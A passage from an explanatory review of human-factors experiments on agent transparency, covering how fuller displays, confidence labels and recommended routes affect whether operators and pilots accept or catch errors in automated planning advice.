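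Because the agent's information was accurate, the experiment tested whether operators notice that an agent has left something out, but not whether they notice false information. In the earlier example of the truck and the jammed river gauge, the operator would see a sensible explanation based on a wrong reading. The experiment gives no evidence that more explanation would help the operator notice the error, and a convincing explanation might make it harder to notice.

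### When is checking the agent worth it?

The agent in these experiments was wrong 37.5% of the time, which is high for a deployed system. If it were wrong less often, operators would have fewer bad plans to catch and more good plans that they could reject by mistake.

Let h be an operator's hit rate and c the rate of correct rejections. The operator does better than someone who accepts everything only if the agent is right less often than

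c / (1 − h + c).

When students saw only the plans, accepting every recommendation would have been the better strategy if the agent were right more than about 70% of the time, or 0.55 / (0.24 + 0.55). This threshold was 84% when the screen also showed reasons, and 88% when it showed reasons and uncertainty. If the agent were right 95% of the time and the students kept the same rates with both shown, they would choose correctly in about 89% of missions, compared with 95% if they accepted every recommendation.

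This calculation treats both mistakes as equally serious, but often they aren't. Rejecting a good plan for a nearly equal backup may waste a few minutes, while accepting a bad one may lose a vehicle or kill someone. The rates would probably change too, since people who rarely see an agent fail may accept more of its advice, good and bad. Still, the experiment's gains came when the agent made many mistakes for operators to catch, and those gains might shrink or disappear with a better planner. Later Australian experiments on a similar task further examined when operators accept an agent's advice and when they check it.

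### Adding predictions

The first experiment provides little evidence about projected-outcome displays. The 2018 review describes the third screen as adding projections, including uncertainty, but the examples in Bhaskara are all about information the agent lacked. Even if the screen did contain predictions, they appeared together with the uncertainty information, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

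Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, report a second experiment, with 53 students. The team used the redesigned screen and gave everyone the agent's reasons, so reasons alone became the plainest version. The next version added predictions, and the fullest added predictions and uncertainty. (The article's abstract lists the versions differently, as plans, reasons, and reasons with uncertainty. The 2018 review and Bhaskara's account of the screens both include a version with predictions, and they are probably right.)

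| Compared with reasons alone | Predictions | Predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices overall | More | More |
| Hits and correct rejections | No clear gain on both | More of both |
| Workload | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Response time | No clear change | Longer |

Predictions therefore helped students choose the better plan, and the fullest screen gave the best results. This is better evidence for projected-outcome displays than the squad-robot experiments, because it concerns decisions. It also suggests that showing uncertainty doesn't always overload people. An operator comparing two plans can use a note about a doubtful assumption to choose between them, though a soldier glancing at a robot may have no use for a faded block.

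It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from prediction. On the screen with reasons alone, the scales showed how much weight the agent gave to each factor. Adding predictions put both plans on those scales. Students could then see what was likely to happen, but they could also compare Plan A and Plan B directly, where previously they had to piece the comparison together from the text. A table comparing the vehicles' current fuel and speed, without a forecast, might have helped almost as much, but the researchers didn't test one.

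In another Army experiment reviewed by Bhaskara, students chose among three routes for a simulated team of soldiers and tried to use as few resources as possible. One version of the display had a bar graph predicting how each route would affect the total. In the first part of the study, the predictions made no difference. In the second, where a robot accompanied the soldiers, students with predictions used more fuel than students who had only the reasons, but less than those with the most basic display. Battery use didn't differ. It isn't clear why predicting fuel use would lead people to use more, and the result may be a fluke, but it shows that a relevant prediction doesn't guarantee a better choice.

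### The most useful screen was the least liked

In the second IMPACT experiment, students rated the version with predictions as the easiest to use and the version with predictions and uncertainty as the hardest, yet they made their best decisions with the latter. When Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) evaluated the interface in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, they noted that showing uncertainty seemed to make it less usable, while performance and reliance on its key parts increased.

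Trust split similarly. Students trusted the agent's analysis of information most when they saw its uncertainty, but they trusted its suggestions most when they saw predictions without uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. It seems reasonable to trust a suggestion less when the display shows that it depends on a guess. In the first experiment, by contrast, trust in the agent's suggestions was highest when uncertainty was shown, but the comparison there was with a screen that gave no reasons at all.

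A designer who chose between these screens by asking people which they preferred would probably remove the uncertainty information and end up with worse decisions. The preference has some basis, though, because the fullest screen took longer to read. Stowers and colleagues describe the delay as a small loss of efficiency. An operator with two minutes to plan a search has time for the fullest screen, but one whose boats are about to meet an intruder may not. Neither experiment varied the time available.

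The researchers also redrew the screen between the experiments, so comparing response times across the two can't show whether predictions slow people down more than reasons do. The first screen placed the pie charts for the two plans one above the other, and students had to compare them piece by piece and made little use of the map. The second screen put both plans on the same scales.

Neither experiment measured SA, as Bhaskara points out, so they can't show whether the students chose better because they understood the situation better, which is the usual argument for such displays. A student who rejected Plan A may have pictured the long search in the woods and seen that Hawk would run short of fuel. Or the student may have learned a simpler rule, such as choosing Plan B whenever a message mentioned something the agent hadn't. Both students would get the mission right, but the second would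 choose a bad plan if Plan B were also wrong. The experiments didn't test this, because Plan B was always right when Plan A was wrong.

Unlike the students, operators of the full IMPACT system can change the constraints the agent works with and ask it for more of its reasoning. This lets them repair a plan that is nearly right, which may be more useful than rejecting it, but it also lets them make mistakes that the students couldn't.

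### A critical agent and a complimentary one

The wording of advice may matter as well as its content. *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming* (Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues, 2017) compared an agent that made critical comments during mission planning with one that made complimentary comments, and also varied how much of its workings the agent showed.

The critical wording improved operators' opinion of the agent and their trust in it, regardless of how much the agent showed. The effect seemed strongest when the agent showed little.

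A possible explanation is that criticism sounds more informative than praise. Praise gives the operator nothing to act on, and an agent that praises every plan soon becomes easy to ignore, while criticism at least suggests that the agent has checked something. If the agent also shows its reasoning, the operator can see whether the criticism is justified and relies less on the agent's tone. That would fit the finding that the effect was stronger when the agent showed little.

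The result gives some reason to think that when a system advises against what its operator wants to do, its designers needn't soften the warning to keep the operator's trust. But if a critical tone earns trust even when the agent explains little, operators may accept bad objections as well as good ones. In the search mission, the student might abandon the correct choice if the agent called Plan B poor without giving a reason. If the agent explained that Plan B is poor because it is slow, the student could reply that speed no longer matters.

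These findings concern what operators thought of the agent, and don't show that criticism helped anyone choose a better plan. Greater trust is an improvement only when the agent is trustworthy.

Experiment participants also tend to have little attachment to a plan. An officer who has spent an hour on one and already defended it to a superior may take a machine's criticism less calmly. However, senior and experienced officers may be used to colleagues criticizing their plans, and so find a critical agent normal. An experiment in which serving officers draw up their own plans and the agent is sometimes wrong would help settle this.

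## When more information makes operators agree more

In the IMPACT experiments, students with fuller displays became better at rejecting a planning agent's bad plans. Researchers at the University of Western Australia, working with Australian defence scientists, have since run a series of experiments on a similar task, in which fuller displays usually helped people accept good advice but rarely helped them catch bad advice.

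### One mission in numbers

For each mission in these experiments, a program called the Recommender proposes one of two uncrewed vehicles as Plan A and leaves the other as Plan B, and a student picks one. Each vehicle has scores for its time to reach the search area, its discoverability (how easily others can spot it) and its fuel consumption, and lower scores are better. The percentage weight of each score changes from mission to mission. Symbols on the map mark hazards such as rain. A hazard changes one of a vehicle's scores by a stated amount, but only if it is on that vehicle's path.

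In this invented mission, time has a weight of 80% and there is one relevant hazard, a storm on the aircraft's path.

| | Weight | Aircraft | Ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 80% | 20, plus 10 for the storm = 30 | 26 |
| Discoverability | 10% | 30 | 45 |
| Fuel | 10% | 40 | 55 |

Without the storm, the aircraft would be better on all three scores. The storm makes it slower than the ground vehicle, and speed is worth 80% of the total. The aircraft is still better on the other two scores, but together they are worth only 20%, so the ground vehicle is the right choice.

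Suppose the Recommender leaves the storm out of its calculation and proposes the aircraft. The simple display shows only how much weight the Recommender gave each score, so the student has to find the storm on the map and do the calculation. The fuller display also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each score and shows the final scores in bar charts, with a symbol above a bar for each hazard the Recommender included. The aircraft's time bar would read 20, with a green outline marking it as better and no storm symbol above it. A student can notice the omission by comparing the chart with the map, but will find nothing wrong with the aircraft from the chart alone.

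The Recommender can also include a hazard but get its size wrong. If it added 4 for the storm instead of 10, the aircraft would score 24 and the Recommender would wrongly propose it. This mistake is harder to spot because the storm symbol would be in the right place. If it added 8, the aircraft would score 28 and the Recommender would correctly propose the ground vehicle despite the error. The researchers included some harmless errors of this kind so that students could not reject every plan with a mistake in it.

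The bars count as projected outcomes because they show each vehicle's scores after the hazards have taken effect. But the fuller display also adds the labels and the workings, so comparing it with the simple display can't isolate the effect of prediction.

### Sensitivity and bias

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment with 131 students. Each completed 200 missions, half with each display, and had up to 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw how confident it was in its advice. The results in this part come from the 64 who did not.

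The researchers separated two things that affect how people use advice: how well they can tell right advice from wrong, and how ready they are to agree with any advice at all. In signal detection theory, the student forms an impression of how good Plan A looks and accepts the plan if that impression passes a threshold. Impressions vary, but on average they are stronger when the plan is right. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression of right plans and the average impression of wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. A student with a d′ of zero can't tell them apart. *Response bias* is the position of the student's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative value means the student leans towards agreeing.

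Let H be the hit rate and M the rate of misuse (wrong advice accepted). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(M)

bias = −½ [z(H) + z(M)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

With the simple display, students accepted 85% of the right advice and rejected 72% of the wrong advice, so M was 28%. The z values are 1.04 and −0.58, which give a sensitivity of 1.62 and a bias of −0.23. The right-hand column shows the results of the same calculation for the fuller display.

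| | Simple display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| All advice accepted | 71% | 75% |
| All correct choices | 82% | 87% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Bias | −0.23 | −0.36 |

The published averages for sensitivity are somewhat higher, at 1.79 and 2.18, because the researchers calculated a score for each student before averaging.

The students' sensitivity improved, but they caught almost no more of the wrong advice because they also became more willing to agree. If their bias had stayed the same, the extra sensitivity would have given them about 89% hits and 77% correct rejections.

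Students also decided faster with the fuller display (10.7 seconds versus 11.9 for correct choices) and rated their workload slightly lower. The bars save students some arithmetic, which would explain both results. But students would also have finished sooner if they had skipped the comparison with the map. The experiment didn't measure situational awareness (SA), so it can't show which of these happened.

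### How much agreement is too much?

It is tempting to treat a bias towards agreeing as a fault, but if an adviser is right three times out of four, a sensible operator should give its advice the benefit of the doubt. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best bias is

ln(share of advice that is wrong / share that is right) / d′

which here is ln(0.25 / 0.75) / 1.95 = −0.56. The students' bias of −0.36 was therefore too weak, if anything. An operator with the ideal bias would catch only 66% of the wrong advice and would still choose correctly in 87% of missions, about the same as the students managed.

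The best bias depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong plan does three times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the best bias is zero, and an operator with the students' sensitivity should catch 84% of the wrong advice, compared with the 73% the students caught. A display that makes people agree more may therefore suit an operator choosing between two delivery routes but be dangerous for one approving a weapon or a low-altitude flight path.

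The advice added little. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the same students chose correctly 84% of the time, slightly more often than they did with advice and the simple display. They exceeded 84% only when they had advice with the fuller display, and even that comparison favors the Recommender, because the students had already practiced by the time they used it. People who can do the task better than the adviser should presumably treat its advice as a second opinion, and the results suggest that the students sometimes didn't.

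### Confidence labels

A label that shows when advice is doubtful might help operators decide when to check it. The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment saw such a label. The Recommender labeled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the researchers had told the students that these meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

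Overall, students with labels did no better than students without them on any measure. But their results for each kind of advice show that they did not ignore the labels.

| Display | Label | Hits | Correct rejections | All correct choices | If all advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Somewhat confident | 85% | 74% | 81% | 60% |
| Simple | Highly confident | 89% | 62% | 86% | 90% |
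| Fuller | Somewhat confident | 89% | 75% | 83% | 60% |
| Fuller | Highly confident | 93% | 67% | 90% | 90% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. When the label was "highly confident", students accepted more of both the good and the bad advice. When it was "somewhat confident", they rejected more of both and took longer to decide. The two shifts roughly cancelled out. The researchers had hoped that a doubtful label would prompt students to use the fuller display to look for the error, but the labels had much the same effect with either display.

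The labels could also improve accuracy only slightly, since an ideal operator with a sensitivity of 2 would choose correctly about 87% of the time without them and 89% with them. Even at 60% confidence, the advice is more likely right than wrong, so the label rarely changes what the operator ought to do. Students with the simple display would have done better to accept all highly confident advice, because they rejected too many good plans for the few bad ones they caught.

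Confidence information seems to work better when low-confidence advice is probably wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts its results with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the adviser's current confidence accepted less wrong advice, but the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and several pilots said they had rejected all of it. Rejecting all low-confidence advice is a good rule with such an adviser, though it also discards the advice that is right.

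A ship-steering task produced the same result as the Australian one. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had participants avoid collisions using an aid that recommended the right direction for 87.5% of turns. Half the participants saw a confidence rating beside each recommendation, but it improved neither their use of the aid nor the safety of their turns. Explaining beforehand which factors the aid used did seem to help. However, that comparison was with participants in an earlier study, and the aid's rules had since changed, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

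### When the adviser is usually right

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fuller display could reduce disuse of an automated adviser that is often wrong and misuse of one that is usually right. The 193 participants were in four groups, and the adviser was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions.

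Everyone saw the predictions, given as final scores for both vehicles. The fuller display also showed the original score, each hazard included, and the amount added or subtracted. Comparing the two displays comes closer than the 2024 experiment to testing whether people use a prediction better when they can see how the machine arrived at it.

Participants had fewer hits with the unreliable adviser than with the reliable one when they couldn't see the adviser's workings, but about the same hit rate with both when they could. Correct decisions were also quicker with the workings shown, averaging 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the fuller display eliminated the extra disuse that comes with unreliable advice.

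That may overstate the result, because accepting a correct plan counted as a hit only if the participant also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the right vehicle but wrongly suspected a calculation error therefore didn't score a hit, even though they had taken good advice. Since the fuller display shows where the errors are, part of its advantage must come from helping participants spot them. That is useful, but it is different from making participants more willing to take good advice.

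The workings made no real difference with the 90%-reliable adviser, where errors are rare and easy to miss. Participants rejected 65% of its wrong plans with the workings and 67% without them. Participants who had the workings rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the 65%-reliable adviser, but the evidence for the drop from 76% to 65% is modest. The 90%-reliable adviser gave faulty information in only 12 of 120 missions, so each participant had few wrong plans to catch, and the statistical test found no clear difference between the two displays in how reliability affected rejection rates.

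Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, found a similar tendency in a different task, deciding whether to close a school because of snow. Showing the data behind the forecast seemed to help most when the forecasts were less reliable. This is a problem for designers, because most are trying to build reliable systems, where showing the data may help less.

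### Getting operators to look

If operators skim a display they have not asked for, they might read it more carefully after choosing to open it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using two experiments with 73 and 88 students and an adviser that was right 80% of the time. Students always got the simple display in some missions, always got the fuller one in others, and could choose in the rest.

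Students chose the fuller display in only 41% of missions, although they didn't have to wait for it. Thirty-three of the 161 students never chose it. In the first experiment, students opened it mostly for missions they had rated as harder. They opened it about equally often for missions marked low risk and high risk, even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate than having either display all the time.

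It is hard to conclude much from this because the fuller display did not clearly improve sensitivity in these experiments, even when students had no choice about using it. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that mixing the two displays from mission to mission, as they did in the first experiment, may have kept students from learning to use the fuller one. In the second experiment they presented each display in its own block of 50 missions, and only students who used the fuller display in the final block showed a clear advantage with it. People may need a few dozen missions to learn what to look for in the bar charts.

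Other remedies have worked no better. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, students whose trust did not match the adviser's reliability received a message to slow down and check the display. The fuller display helped them, but the message brought no further improvement. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, students had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. They were less accurate with 12 seconds, and the fuller display helped but did not make up for the lost time.

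Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the team's experiments, including their own two disappointing ones, to see whether the fuller display works at all. On average, the fuller display raised hits, sensitivity, trust and perceived usability, and reduced decision time and workload. It also increased the bias towards agreeing and did not reliably improve correct rejections. The pooled result is stronger evidence than any single experiment, though all six used students and more or less the same task.

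IMPACT's better results on bad plans may be due to the kind of error involved. Its agent could flag a doubtful assumption, but the Recommender can't warn about a hazard it has missed, so the student has to notice that a symbol is absent. Real systems can make either kind of error, but they can flag uncertainty only about the kind their designers anticipated.

### An experiment in which accuracy fell

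In 2021 Bhaskara and a larger team published an experiment on a similar vehicle task. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the fuller display in that experiment increased the bias towards agreeing, reduced correct rejections and lowered sensitivity. All four earlier experiments in the team's pooled analysis found higher sensitivity with the fuller display, so the analysis can't have included the 2021 one. Including it would presumably weaken the pooled result.

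Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe a study of "the Recommender", which appears to be the same experiment, as a success. They write that it found more accurate decisions and that no study in their review found accuracy getting worse.

One of these accounts may be mistaken, but both could be right if they use "accuracy" differently. For example, an adviser might be right in 80 missions out of 100. With a simple display, an operator accepts 68 of the 80 good plans and rejects 15 of the 20 bad ones, making 83 correct choices. With a fuller display, the operator accepts 74 good plans and rejects only 10 bad ones, making 84 correct choices, but sensitivity falls from 1.71 to 1.44. Because most of the advice is good, anything that makes operators agree more will tend to increase the number of correct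 choices, even if they have become worse at judging the advice.

### Why the reviews disagree

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments and is mostly favourable. In six, people responded to a machine's proposals. Three of these found that people with more information accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones, and none found a rise in workload. Results for SA were mixed across all 17. The reviewers summarised the findings in words because many of the original reports left out the statistics needed to combine them. A study with 10 participants could therefore count about as much as one with 176. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the job. In one experiment with licensed nuclear operators, extra screens showing what the plant's automation was doing made them worse at detecting problems.

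In a 2023 meta-analysis, Sargent, Walters and Wickens combined the results of many experiments. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. According to Short, their analysis found that adding information about the automation reduced errors by 0.99, increased trust by 0.81 and increased dependence on the automation by 0.45. Errors fell by only 0.44 when the automation had failed, compared with 1.02 in routine use. Dependence rose by 0.92 in cases of failure and by only 0.22 in routine use. It is odd that people could depend more on failed automation and still make fewer errors, but the two averages may come from different sets of experiments. The smaller reduction in errors after a failure fits the Australian results, in which the fuller display helped mainly when the advice was right.

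Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion, finding "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but combined only those that made the same kind of comparison, such as between displays that differed only in one added type of information. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* describes an analysis of ten such studies, which could not establish that the extra information improved performance on average.

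Much of the disagreement comes from what each review combined. Pharmer and colleagues explain that Sargent's team counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm all as forms of transparency. This gives a large pool of studies and a clear average, but the average covers things that work differently. In the Australian task, the bar charts helped and the confidence labels did not, so a designer couldn't use their average effect to choose between them. Rajabiyazdi's stricter grouping avoids this problem but leaves only a few studies in each group. Ten small experiments can easily miss a moderate benefit, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

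Rajabiyazdi and Sargent's team also addressed different questions. The summary figures from Sargent's team describe the average effect across systems that researchers had already tested, while Rajabiyazdi was interested in the range of effects a new system might have. The average can be positive even though the next display has a fair chance of making things worse. For example, if the true effect averages 0.3 across all systems and has a standard deviation of 0.4 between them, about 95% of systems will have effects between −0.5 and 1.1.

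The favourable reviews are probably right that more information tends to help, and Rajabiyazdi is right that nobody should count on it for a particular display. The size of the average benefit is also uncertain. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, the tendency of successful experiments to be published more often than failures. If that bias is present, all three reviews overstate the benefit. Designers worried about dangerous advice have another reason for caution, because a single "performance" score can improve while operators catch fewer of the errors that matter.

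## A recommended route or a map of safe routes for helicopter pilots

The planning programs for uncrewed vehicles always recommended one plan, and researchers varied how much information came with it. A display could instead show every safe option and recommend none. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in a flight simulator at Delft University of Technology. Pilots chose worse routes when the display recommended one, but they felt most confident with that display.

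### Showing the limits instead of the answer

Designers call a display constraint-based if it shows all the safe or feasible options. The idea comes from ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990 for complicated systems such as nuclear power plants. "Ecological" refers to the operator's working environment.

Vicente and Rasmussen started from the fact that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong. A display built around expected tasks may be useless in an unexpected one, but the limits set by physics, fuel and procedure still apply. If the screen shows those limits, the operator may find a solution the designers never considered.

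For the supply truck at the fork, a constraint-based display might shade all the ground the truck could reach on 30 litres of fuel and mark the ford as passable for the next 33 minutes. It would not recommend a road, but an operator who knew of a farm bridge missing from the planner's list of routes could see immediately whether the truck had enough fuel to reach it.

*Understanding the Use of Automation in Helicopters* (Friesen, 2023), a dissertation that includes the Delft experiment, gives reasons to test this idea in helicopters. Most helicopter pilots must keep their hands on the controls almost continuously. They often fly close to the ground, and on rescue or ambulance flights they may have to change plans at short notice. A ready-made route is attractive because they have little attention to spare for planning, but they have little to spare for checking the route either.

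### How the computer found its routes

In the simulator experiment, pilots flew to three targets in a fixed order and hovered at each for ten seconds. They had to take the shortest route that avoided circular areas of bad weather. They had enough fuel to fly straight to every target, plus 4 km for detours.

The computer considered only one-turn routes, in which the helicopter flies straight to a turning point and then straight to the target. It worked in three steps:

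1. It laid a grid of 201 by 101 points over the area between the helicopter and the target, which gave 20,301 possible turning points.
2. It marked a point as unsafe if either straight stretch of the route would enter bad weather, and as safe otherwise.
3. It calculated how much longer each safe route was than the direct line.

If H is the helicopter, P the turning point and T the target, the extra distance is

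|HP| + |PT| − |HT|.

Suppose the target is 8 km ahead and the turning point is halfway there but 3 km to one side. Each stretch is then 5 km long, so the detour adds 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 km. All the turning points that add the same distance lie on an ellipse around the direct line.

Pilots flew with three displays:

- **Plain map.** This showed the helicopter, the targets, the bad weather and the direct distances.
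- **Recommended route.** This added a line through the safe turning point with the smallest extra distance, and gave the extra distance for each leg of the flight.
- **Map of safe routes.** This shaded the area containing every safe turning point and drew ellipses for detours of 1, 2, 3 and 4 km. Pilots could select an ellipse and point the helicopter's nose at the place on it where they wanted to turn. Another ellipse on each later leg showed how large a detour the remaining fuel would allow.

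### Two situations the computer could not handle

Eight pilots took part, with an average of 1,500 flight hours. Five had private licences and three had commercial or higher ones. Each flew two courses with all three displays. The first leg of each course was ordinary, but on the second leg the computer's information was incomplete or wrong.

On one course, two areas of bad weather blocked the way, with a gap between them. The shortest route went through the gap but needed two turns, so the computer could not find it. The recommended line went around both areas, and the shaded map also left out the two-turn route.

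On the other course, a new area of bad weather appeared as the pilot began the second leg. All three displays showed it on the map, but the computer's calculations did not include it. The recommended line therefore ran through it, and some of the shaded turning points were no longer safe. The new weather also changed which way around was shorter. The ellipses remained correct, because the length of a detour doesn't depend on the weather.

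The table shows how often pilots chose the best route.

| Leg | Plain map | Recommended route | Map of safe routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Shorter route with two turns | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New bad weather | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In the 16 unusual situations, pilots made the best choice only 6 times with the recommendation. They did much better with the other two displays. The article's abstract gives 14 best choices for each, but the detailed results add up to 16 for the plain map and 15 for the map of safe routes. The detailed results are probably right, since they reproduce the published test statistics.

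With only eight pilots, some of the difference could be luck. Friesen and colleagues ran five follow-up tests on each course. Because running more tests makes a false positive more likely, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.01. The probability that chance alone would produce differences this large is about 0.006 for the two-turn route, which meets the threshold, and 0.018 for new weather, which does not. An exact calculation from the counts, which suits such a small group better, gives about 0.008 and 0.037, so the conclusions are the same. The evidence that the recommendation led pilots to miss the two-turn route is therefore fairly good, but the new-weather result is only suggestive.

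The experiment could hardly have shown that the recommendation improved route choices, because pilots with the plain map already chose perfectly. On a map crowded with bad weather, the computer might well find better routes than a busy pilot. The computer also failed on half of the legs the researchers counted, which is even more often than the IMPACT agent failed. The results therefore don't show how often a recommendation would do more harm than good in service.

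### Longer routes and fuel misjudgements

No pilot followed the recommendation into bad weather, but poor choices made flights longer. On the two-turn leg, routes were about 750 metres longer on average with the recommendation than with the other displays. Flying the extra distance takes only about 15 seconds at the maximum permitted speed of 100 knots, but it uses almost a fifth of the reserve fuel. The pilots who went the wrong way around the new weather flew up to 2 km farther than necessary, which uses half the reserve.

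Before each leg, pilots also predicted whether they had enough fuel to finish it. The researchers excluded one pilot's predictions because that pilot kept pushing the controls to their limits, which made the simulated helicopter behave oddly. When new weather appeared, three of the other seven pilots wrongly thought they had enough fuel with the recommended route, and all three had chosen the longer way around. One pilot made this mistake with the map of safe routes, and none did with the plain map. The difference between the displays was not statistically significant, even before any correction.

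The recommendation seemed to help pilots predict whether their fuel would last for the rest of the course. On the course without new weather, no pilot overestimated their fuel with the recommendation, while pilots did so in 4 of 14 predictions with the plain map and 5 of 14 with the map of safe routes. This is probably because the recommendation display gave the length of the detour on every leg, while pilots using the other displays had to estimate the later detours themselves. But the difference only just passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the researchers tested many measures, so it may instead be due to chance.

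### Feeling aware and feeling confident

Pilots' ratings of their situational awareness (SA) on the SART questionnaire and of their workload on the NASA-TLX did not differ reliably between displays. On the two-turn course, SART scores were if anything slightly higher with the recommendation, although six of the eight pilots had missed the best route. Self-ratings can't reflect such an error unless pilots notice it. A few did notice during the flight, and one remarked, "I think through the middle would have been faster."

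The unchanged scores are weak evidence that the displays did not affect awareness, because only a large difference would show up among seven pilots. Asking the pilots to point out the shortest route, as an experimenter using SAGAT might, would have tested their awareness more directly.

Friesen and colleagues report that pilots preferred the recommendation, even in new weather when it was plainly wrong. Friesen's dissertation shows that this finding rests on a narrower question, how far pilots agreed with the statement "I felt confident using the display." Confidence differed reliably between displays overall and was highest with the recommendation, but the displays did not differ reliably in ordinary conditions. When new weather appeared, confidence in the plain map tended to fall while confidence in the recommendation held up, but no single display's change was reliable. Pilots felt most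 confident with the display that led to their worst choices, but this doesn't prove they would choose it for their own cockpit.

The pilots also rated both advanced displays as better support for route planning than the plain map, although neither improved their choices. Friesen calls this an "illusion of improved decision-making support" in the case of recommendations. Another possible explanation is that pilots reasonably valued a display that saved effort on the many legs where its advice was good.

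### Why the line misled pilots

With a plain map, a pilot who notices bad weather has to work out possible routes around it, compare them and choose one. A recommended route lets the pilot skip these steps and follow the line. A pilot who never looks for other routes is unlikely to find one through the gap. The longer route also looked safe, so nothing on the screen prompted pilots to reconsider it.

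In new weather the line was visibly wrong, and every pilot departed from it. But half of them stayed on the same side and went around the new obstacle, although the other side was now shorter. Friesen and colleagues suggest that these pilots used the line, which was still on the screen, as a starting point for their next plan. This differs from the bias towards agreeing with advice in the Australian experiments, because these pilots had already rejected the advice as it stood.

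The map of safe routes avoided this problem but did no better than the plain map. Pilots said it was hard to learn and required too much calculation while flying. Some tried out turning points on both sides of the weather, while others never set one and looked only at the ellipses. Its good results may be partly due to pilots ignoring it. Pilots had only a short time to practise, so more training might help. The experiment supports leaving out the recommendation more strongly than it supports adding the ellipses.

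*Design and evaluation of a constraint-based head-up display for helicopter obstacle avoidance* (2021), an earlier study by the Delft team, found a somewhat different pattern among 12 pilots avoiding obstacles in low-level flight. Neither a recommendation nor a constraint-based display significantly changed measured performance. Both tended to reduce workload and improve SA, especially the constraint-based display. Pilots preferred the recommendation in normal conditions and the constraint-based display in unexpected situations. Friesen suggests that advice does more harm when it covers long-range planning while the pilot is busy flying by hand. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to test it.

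### Airline pilots choosing where to land

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem with 32 airline pilots in four groups of eight. In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the pilots had to choose another airport. The computer's top recommendation was Hanover, but it did not account for the other flights diverting there, which would soon fill the airport.

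The first group had a plain table of airports. The second also had the computer's recommendations. The third had hints instead of recommendations. These were yellow and red highlights on possible problems at each airport, which the group could consult throughout the flight. The fourth had the hints during normal flight and recommendations once the emergency began.

| Support | Chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
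|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone did reliably worse than the group with the plain table. That result (p = 0.02) would narrowly fail a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons, but it is in the same direction as the Delft experiment's result and comes from more pilots.

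The computer's hints marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, a good alternative. Pilots considered the runways acceptable but found the red hard to ignore, and one admitted looking at Hanover because of it. Colour on a constraint-based display could steer pilots in the same way, even without a recommendation.

Recommendations did not reliably save time compared with hints in any of the three scenarios, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot compared the computer's recommendation to a captain naming an airport before asking the first officer, who will then tend to agree. As a remedy, some pilots proposed that the computer withhold its recommendation until the pilot has decided.

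### Rating a predicted landing path

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had people decide before they saw the computer's recommendation. They also tested whether people judge a plan better if they must first rate each of its predicted results.

The participants were online volunteers with no special experience. Each played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided ten times whether to land a probe. The computer proposed a landing path and showed six charts of what would happen on it, covering speed at each altitude, heating rate, total heat, acceleration, position over the ground and confidence in the landing. Shading marked the safe, risky and dangerous ranges.

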